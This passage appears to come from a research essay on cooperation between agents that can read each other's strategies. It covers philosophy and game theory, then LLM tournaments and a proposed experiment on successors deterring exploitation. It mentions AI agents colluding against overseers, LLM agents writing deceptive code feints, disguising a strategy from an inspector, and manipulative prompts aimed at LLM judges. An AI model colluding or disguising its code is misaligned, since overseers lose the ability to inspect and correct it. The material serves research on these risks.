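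Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of transparency, all with behavioural information: 0.03 with a caution of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 with a caution of 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 with a caution of 0.9. Partly cooperative equilibria exist in these ranges, but the populations never settled. They cycled among four programs, with both sides cooperating about 20% of the time.

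These results depend on how long a proof that a search failed has to be, which is an unsolved problem. The figures assume that such proofs are too long to fit within a program's budget. If they do fit, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear as transparency rises.

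The table shows a trade-off. Programs that need only even odds can cooperate when they know very little about each other, but they risk cooperating with an exploiter they have misjudged, while programs that require certainty need to see everything. We can't infer from eight hand-picked programs how much of a real agent a successor would have to see. Duclaux and colleagues care where this threshold lies because cooperation between AI agents may mean collusion against their overseers, who would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

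### Recognising a trustworthy agent

Before anyone wrote programs that read each other, philosophers were asking how visible an agent's character has to be. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compares two kinds of agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action with the highest payoff for itself. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argues that a self-interested agent should want to be a constrained maximiser.

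Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out the simplest version of the argument, in which everyone's disposition is transparent. With the payoffs used here, a straightforward maximiser always gets 1, because nobody cooperates with it. A constrained maximiser gets 2 when it meets another constrained maximiser and 1 otherwise, so it does better as long as it has any chance of meeting one.

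Gauthier accepted that people are not transparent. He called them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Constrained maximisers then sometimes fail to recognise each other, and sometimes trust a straightforward maximiser that exploits them. Let m be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let x be the probability that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit a constrained one when they meet. In all other cases both defect. If a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers, the average payoffs are:

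- constrained: 1 + rm − (1 − r)x
- straightforward: 1 + 2rx

So constrained maximisers do better when m/x is greater than 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained, they must succeed in cooperating with each other more than three times as often as exploiters fool them. If only a tenth are constrained, the ratio must exceed 11, and even when nearly everyone is, it must exceed 2. Agents that can read dispositions only slightly better than chance would therefore do better to be straightforward maximisers.

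Mintoff points out a gap in the argument even when dispositions are transparent. Suppose I will cooperate if and only if I expect you to, and you will cooperate if and only if you expect me to. We may both know this and still have no reason to expect cooperation, because each expectation depends on the other. Two FairBots solve this problem by Löb's theorem, but Gauthier's agents have no such procedure. They could cooperate with anyone they believe to be a constrained maximiser, but that would make the definition of a constrained maximiser circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that they look for a separate property, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. An inspector could test for that by moving first, provided the agent didn't know it was a test.

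Gauthier's argument also assumes that the agents are roughly equal in power. In Mintoff's version, neither is strong enough to force the other to cooperate. A stronger party that can take what it wants doesn't need the weaker one's trust. The argument, like the trust game, is therefore more relevant to whether a successor would trust the stronger party.

### Expecting a leak

An agent might hold back because it believes its plans might leak, whether or not anyone is observing it. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives the example of two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p. Each firm has to discuss its plan with its board first, and believes that the plan will reach the other firm with probability ε. Each also believes that the other firm will sue if it hears of a plan to sue, and won't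 otherwise. Neither firm then sues as long as pε exceeds r. Halpern and Pass also remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, an agent that plans to defect gets 1 instead of 3 if its plan leaks. If the agent is sure the other side would otherwise cooperate, a leak has to be at least 50% likely to deter it. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses the same kind of detection probability to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas. If the agent thinks the other side would cooperate with probability β, and would detect a plan to defect with probability α, then cooperating is at least as good as defecting when αβ is 1/2 or more. If β is 80%, α has to be at least 62.5%.

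Halpern and Pass also find that rationality rules out very little if players can hold any beliefs about how others would react to a change of plan. They exclude a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy, then repeat the check on the strategies that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating brings 2 at best and defecting brings 1 at worst, so cooperation survives along with defection.

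The result is harsher in the bare running example, where the weaker party has no move. Sparing it brings at most 2 and exploiting it brings at least 3, so no belief about leaks could justify sparing it. If a successor may follow, sparing might bring 4 in total and exploiting only 3, so a belief that the successor would find out can justify restraint. But exploiting might also bring 5, so it remains rational for an agent with different beliefs.

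### Resemblance

A successor might not need to understand the stronger party if it can see how similar the two are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that see only one number, a measure of how differently they make the decision at hand. Each agent cooperates if the number is at or below its own threshold.

In the paper's main example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both agents have a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.1 and that agent defects 20% of the time. But the gap also raises the number the other agent sees, so the other agent defects 10% of the time. With the payoffs used here, each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2. The first agent gains 0.2 and loses 0.2, so it has no reason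 to make the change. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 and exploitation 4, it would still gain 0.2 but lose 0.3, so it would have a reason not to.

This works because an agent that becomes more inclined to defect also becomes visibly different. If the number were always the same, the equilibria would be those of the original game. With a suitable measure, even a signal with just two values can support any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. Such an outcome can be lopsided. For example, one agent might always cooperate while the other defects a third of the time, giving them average payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3. The paper shows that more natural measures of difference avoid this in symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best equilibrium for both players then gives them equal payoffs. A stronger party that could choose the measure might prefer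 a less natural one that allows outcomes lopsided in its favor.

The paper also reports experiments with neural networks trained to play such games. Networks that started out random and learned to respond to each other usually ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave similarity scores to nine language models playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores.

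Kundu and colleagues propose a new kind of equilibrium to describe the reasoning of the models that responded. In it, an agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. With the payoffs used here, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection expects a payoff of 3 − 2b, so cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2. A causal decision theorist rejects this evidential reasoning.

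The models were poor judges of whether a similarity score was meaningful. The benchmark Kundu and colleagues used to compute the score hardly mattered, and some models responded even to scores that were pure noise. When models read each other's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated each other as very similar. A stronger party could exploit an agent like this by claiming to resemble it.

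The resemblance also has to be in how the two parties treat the weak. A successor and a stronger party may agree about mathematics, physics and most of decision theory, and still treat the weak quite differently. A similarity score based on all of these would be high, and would hardly change if the stronger party began exploiting the weak.

### Preferences that others can see, and agents that can fake them

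Economists have asked what kinds of agent would evolve if others could see their preferences. In a 2007 paper by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, agents act on preferences that may differ from the payoffs that determine how fast they multiply. If agents can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If they can't, stable outcomes have to be Nash equilibria of the game defined by those payoffs.

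Even unreliable recognition could let cooperation spread among defectors. Suppose everyone defects and gets 1, and then a few newcomers arrive who cooperate when they recognise one another and defect otherwise. If each recognises the other with probability p, independently, a newcomer averages 1 + p when it meets another newcomer. It still gets 1 against everyone else, so the newcomers multiply as long as p is above zero. Dekel and colleagues likewise found that a tiny amount of observability can destabilise some inefficient equilibria.

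But an impostor that looks like a newcomer and always defects would average 1 + 2p against them and multiply even faster. The efficient outcome survives only if agents can't fake their preferences.

Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin later allowed for such fakes. In their model, sophistication is costly, and a more sophisticated agent can sometimes deceive a less sophisticated one about its preferences and intentions. When deception fails, both see the truth. They find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further assumptions, these outcomes are stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

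In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, suppose a deceiver's extra sophistication lowers its payoff by k per encounter, and that it fools its opponent with probability d and cooperates whenever the deception fails. Its average payoff is then 2 + d − k, so it gains from deception when d is greater than k. The stronger party may already be far more sophisticated than the weaker one for reasons unrelated to deception. In that case k is close to zero, and it gains from deceiving the weaker party even if it seldom succeeds.

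This is bad news for a weaker party that hopes to protect itself by reading the stronger one. A successor is better placed because it is the more sophisticated of the two. It still has to be better at spotting disguises than the stronger party is at making them, and general superiority doesn't guarantee that, because hiding one line in a very large program may be much easier than finding it.

### Disclosing only some things to some agents

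An honest agent may also have reasons to keep an inspector out. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 2 may be weak or strong, and only country 2 knows which. It also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the other place, so it doesn't attack while it has to guess. Inspectors who came to assess country 2's strength would also discover where the weak point is.

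This can lead to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1, a weak country 2 would win a war 30% of the time and a strong one 70%, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A weak country 2 accepts any offer of at least 0.2, and a strong one accepts only 0.6 or more. If country 1 thinks both are equally likely, it does better on average by offering 0.2, and a strong country 2 then fights. A strong country 2 could let the inspectors in and get an offer of 0.6. But that is no better than it expects from war, and country 1 would then attack its weak point. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that leaves them 0.2 worse off in total.

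Economists usually expect agents to disclose what they can prove, because others take silence as a bad sign. The agent with the best news discloses it, then the agent with the next best news does the same to avoid being mistaken for one with worse news, and so on. This argument can fail if disclosure has a downside for the agent, or if the inspector isn't sure that the agent can disclose. It fails in the war example because proving strength also reveals a secret.

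In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side makes its disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments. Country 2 could open its bases to country 1 only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and to offer, say, 0.7. Both would then do better than in a war with a strong country 2. If all players can make such commitments, an achievable outcome is an equilibrium whenever it gives each player at least as much as that player could get while being punished by the others. The players must also withhold their secrets from anyone who breaks the arrangement, who could otherwise use those secrets to avoid punishment.

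A stronger party may therefore have an innocent reason to hide part of its procedure from a successor, because its code might reveal how to break into it as well as how it treats the weak. If it can prove how it treats the weak without revealing how to break into it, the successor no longer has to take its good conduct on trust. If it can't, the successor has to promise not to use what it learns, and the stronger party can't easily enforce that promise.

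### Procedures that change

A successor that reads the stronger party's procedure sees only the current version. The stronger party may have exploited the weaker one under an earlier procedure, then adopted a better procedure before the successor arrived. Suppose it can do this without leaving a trace in the new procedure 60% of the time. A successor that relies on the procedure alone then catches 40% of exploiters, which is too few to deter anyone in the running example, even if it never punishes an innocent agent. If the successor can also see the record, changing the procedure doesn't hide the earlier offence. The successor may still need the procedure to judge whether the victim was in good standing.

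The stronger party might also change its procedure after the inspection. This matters to a successor deciding whether to trust the stronger party, but not to one that only wants to punish past exploitation. A full reading of the procedure would include the conditions under which it rewrites itself, so the successor could predict a planned change. The successor couldn't predict a change caused by an outside event unless it could also predict the event.

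The stronger party could even leave its own decision procedure unchanged and build a second agent to do the exploiting. A successor could then read the stronger party's entire procedure, correctly predict that it will never harm anyone again, and still miss the second agent's exploitation.

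## Experiments with readable strategies written by language models

A language model can read an unfamiliar strategy, written in English or code, and work out how that strategy would treat another player. Researchers and hobbyists have used this ability to run contests in which each strategy can respond to the text of the others.

### A dictator game with open strategies

In a *dictator game*, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division, so the recipient is as helpless as the weaker party in the running example. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* describes tournaments of such games run by Michael Glass. Participants submit strategies of a few paragraphs in ordinary English, and each strategy is paired with every other. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, reads both players' strategies and determines what the dictator's strategy requires.

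A player's score is the logarithm of what it receives. In one tournament, the dictator has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. Taking them all instead of sharing raises the dictator's score by ln 60 − ln 30, or about 0.69. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the scoring needs a minimum for a recipient that gets nothing. If the minimum is one unit, the recipient loses about 3.4, nearly five times what the dictator gains. In the running example, the victim loses only twice what the exploiter gains.

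Nine strategies took part in this tournament. The table gives each one's rule as dictator and how dictators treated it as recipient in 49 of the rounds. It leaves out the rounds with tiger as dictator, since tiger always takes.

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Dictators that shared with it | Dictators that took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with one another | 7 | 0 |
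| mirror | Strategies that would share with it | 4 | 0 |
| conditional-cooperator | Strategies that cooperate conditionally | 6 | 1 |
| anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem cooperative, and not only towards their own copies | 5 | 1 |
| hard-line | Strategies that are neither selfish nor "overly generous" | 3 | 1 |
| chivalry | Strategies that would share with someone who always shares | 3 | 1 |
| friend-to-all | Everyone | 4 | 2 |
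| intelligence | Strategies whose choice depends on the recipient | 4 | 2 |
| tiger | Nobody | 0 | 5 |

The rows cover different sets of dictators, so small differences between them mean little. But being readable clearly hurt tiger, since all five dictators took everything from it. Friend-to-all had no defence, yet four of six dictators shared with it. The two that didn't share were hard-line, in *Round 71*, and intelligence, in *Round 26*. Hard-line's rule treats unconditional sharing as a fault, and intelligence's rule excludes friend-to-all because friend-to-all's choice never depends on the recipient.

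Chivalry is the nearest thing in the tournament to a successor that follows the chain rule, because it judges a recipient by how that recipient would treat somebody harmless. Its decisions can be compared with how the same recipients treated friend-to-all:

| Recipient | What it does to friend-to-all | What chivalry does to it |
|---|---|---|
| universalizability | Shares | Shares |
| hard-line | Takes | Takes |
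| intelligence | Takes | Takes |
| tiger | Takes | Takes |
| conditional-cooperator | Shares | Takes |

Hard-line gained 30 units by taking from friend-to-all, and missed out on 30 when chivalry took from it in *Round 32*. On the logarithmic scale, the loss outweighs the gain as long as a recipient with nothing counts as having fewer than 15 units. So if nothing else changed, a single judge among nine strategies would give hard-line a reason to spare friend-to-all. But hard-line follows its text without calculating its score, so we can't learn from the tournament whether the prospect of being judged deters anyone.

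In *Round 20*, Hard-line also took everything from chivalry. Its rule counts any strategy that won't share with it as selfish, even one that is punishing it. An exploiter and the strategy judging it can therefore each treat the other as the offender. The good-standing rule avoids this only if every strategy applies the same standard.

The last row of the table looks like a mistake. Conditional-cooperator shared with friend-to-all in *Round 36*, so chivalry should have shared with conditional-cooperator, but it took everything in *Round 63*. The model may have read conditional-cooperator's rule differently the second time. In *Round 29*, where hard-line meets universalizability, the model first suggests in its written reasoning that universalizability is overly generous because it would share with unconditional sharers. The model then rereads the definition, decides that only sharing with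 *selfish* strategies counts as overly generous, and shares. In a chain of successors, mistakes like the one in *Round 63* would raise e, the chance that a successor exploits an agent that spared.

The model also has to decide cases that the rules leave open. When mirror meets itself, each copy should share if and only if the other would, so the rule allows both to share or both to take. For two FairBots, Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity by implying that they cooperate. In *Round 12*, the model simply shared.

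### Does such a contest reward persuasive writing?

A reader of Glass's post objected that participants would end up writing adversarial prompts. The most successful strategy might be a text that makes any model that reads it generous, whatever rule the dictator is supposed to follow. The reader suggested going back to programs, which could examine or run each other's source code.

Glass replied that he reviews the strategies by hand and rejects clear attempts to manipulate the model. He thinks the program approach has proved unworkable because it is too hard to write a program that can analyse another program complex enough to do the same.

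An earlier contest supports him on the second point. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample program that cooperates with any opponent that would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, which is chivalry's test written as code. There were 21 entries, some of them intricate. But according to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three ignored their opponents' source code and acted randomly, and the winner was more likely to defect than cooperate.

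Manual review is a weaker answer to the first point. It can catch a strategy that gives the model orders, but an honest description of a rule can also be flattering. Universalizability is described in its own text as a strategy that cooperates with strategies "that create good worlds", and every dictator in the count shared with it. Its rule may merit that treatment, or the wording may have helped. Glass could test this by having another model restate each strategy in neutral words and rerunning the tournament.

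### Programs written by language models

Language models have made Glass's complaint about programs less pressing, because they can write and read code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models read it. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. A successor would want to know something very similar, whether an agent exploits those who never retaliate.

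The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names with uninformative ones. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Asking other models to reason step by step made them much more accurate. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

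If a successor read programs with 88% accuracy and made both kinds of mistake equally often, it would exploit 88% of exploiters and 12% of agents that spared, so q − e would be 0.76. In the running example, the successor could deter the stronger party if it was at least 66% likely to arrive, compared with 50% for a perfect reader. The models tested were from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But nobody had written the programs to mislead them, as a stronger party might.

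Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write programs that played against each other. They used Kimi K2, an open-weight model, and gave it one of three sets of instructions. A *payoff-maximising* agent tried to score as much as possible. A *cooperative* agent did the same but had to avoid deceiving or exploiting its opponent. A *deceptive* agent was free to mislead its opponent through the logic or presentation of its code.

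Each pair of agents wrote ten programs in succession. Before writing a new one, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and the history of play. Each program then played ten rounds, during which it could read the opposing program. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing in two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent collects one.

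Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs by purpose. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' programs, sometimes copied an opponent's logic, and rarely attempted exploitation. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to make significant use of feints, which are pieces of code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Payoff-maximising agents mixed attack and defence. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result.

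Deceptive agents did not score much higher than the opponents they tried to deceive. Agents of all three kinds generally scored highest against cooperative opponents, though the other two kinds exploited them only moderately.

The programs read each other's code most in the first of the ten rounds of writing, and much less afterwards. But the agents kept responding to each other by reading the opponent's previous program before writing their own, and GPT-4o judged fewer than 10% of the later programs to be independent of that previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which need only the history of play. A successor that meets the stronger party once has no such history with it, so it would still have to read the stronger party's code.

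The researchers calculated how a population with equal numbers of payoff-maximising, cooperative and deceptive agents would change if agents that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better there because Tit-for-Tat is easy to write, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time that is harder to put into a program. They also acknowledge that the models may have learned about well-known strategies in training. Since all the agents ran on one model, the results may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

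### Improving code against code

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) represent each agent's policy as readable source code, because other agents can't interpret the millions of numbers in a neural network. While the opponent's code stays fixed, a language model writes a program in response and revises it using the scores from play and tests that check whether the code runs. The model repeatedly revises each agent's program in this way, in response to the others.

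Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a cooperative task in which agents forage on a grid. This is evidence that language models can make one agent's code depend usefully on another's. But agents do well in such tasks by working together, so these results are little evidence of whether an agent would refrain from exploiting another when it could.

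| Experiment | Is power unequal? | Does the reader expect a stronger reader? | Is the visible strategy binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* | Yes, but every strategy plays both roles | It will meet readers with power over it, but none that read better | Yes, as the model interprets it |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | No | No, only an opponent running on the same model | For ten rounds of play, after which the agent can rewrite it |
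| Lin and colleagues | No | No | Until the next revision |

Softmax runs a tournament that publishes agents' past moves but not their strategies. In its game, Ledger, eight agents controlled by language models play under permanent aliases. Over 14 rounds, each agent meets every other twice, in Prisoner's Dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. An agent can build a reputation under its alias, but the others can't check how it would behave in a situation that hasn't come up.

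### A direct test of the chain argument

A direct test needs at least three agents. A has no move. B writes a strategy specifying whether it will spare or exploit A, and a separate copy of the model carries it out, so B can't change its mind. C then arrives with probability p, which B knew when it wrote the strategy. C reads the strategy and decides whether to spare or exploit B. The payoffs are those of the running example, and each agent has instructions to maximise its own total.

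The first experiment would test whether B responds to the threat. C would be a simple program that follows the good-standing rule, and B would know this. If B understands its position, it should exploit A when p is below 1/2 and spare A when p is above 1/2. About 100 runs at each value of p would be enough to distinguish a 40% exploitation rate from a 60% rate by the usual statistical standards.

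Language models often behave considerately even when they have nothing to gain, so B might spare A when p is zero. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group in which C arrives just as often but can't see anything about B. Only the difference between the groups would count as deterrence. A third group, in which C receives a signal that B knows is meaningless, would show whether B reacts to it anyway, as some models did in Kundu and colleagues' experiments.

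The second experiment would replace the program with a language model to find out what rule C chooses. C would receive pairs of strategies that differ only in how they treat A. The difference in how often C exploits the two is q − e, which determines whether the chain condition holds. C would also need its own possible successor, since otherwise it has no selfish reason to spare anyone. If B chose sensibly in the first experiment but q − e were close to zero, then B could respond to a judge, but other models wouldn't act as one.

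The researchers should also vary separately whether B can read A and whether C can read B. Since A can't act, reading A shouldn't affect B's choice. If it does, B is responding to something in A's text, such as a plea for mercy, and not to its own payoffs. B's prose could sway C in the same way, so B should instead fill in a form with its choice for each situation. Letting a separate group write freely would show how much persuasion matters.

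Researchers could vary ability by using models of different strength. In the natural order, A is the weakest and C the strongest. Swapping B and C would test whether a less capable successor can still deter B. In some runs, B could show C a different strategy from the one it follows, and C could question B or test it on simulated victims before deciding. Researchers could then measure how often the disguise works, and whether it works less often when C is more capable than B.

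The researchers could use longer chains to test the predictions about memory and known endings. With payoffs that vary slightly for private reasons, they could compare chains in which each agent sees only the previous agent's act with chains in which it reads the previous agent's strategy. Telling every agent which one is last should bring exploitation back in both kinds of chain, though perhaps not immediately, because agents near the start would have to reason through the whole chain.
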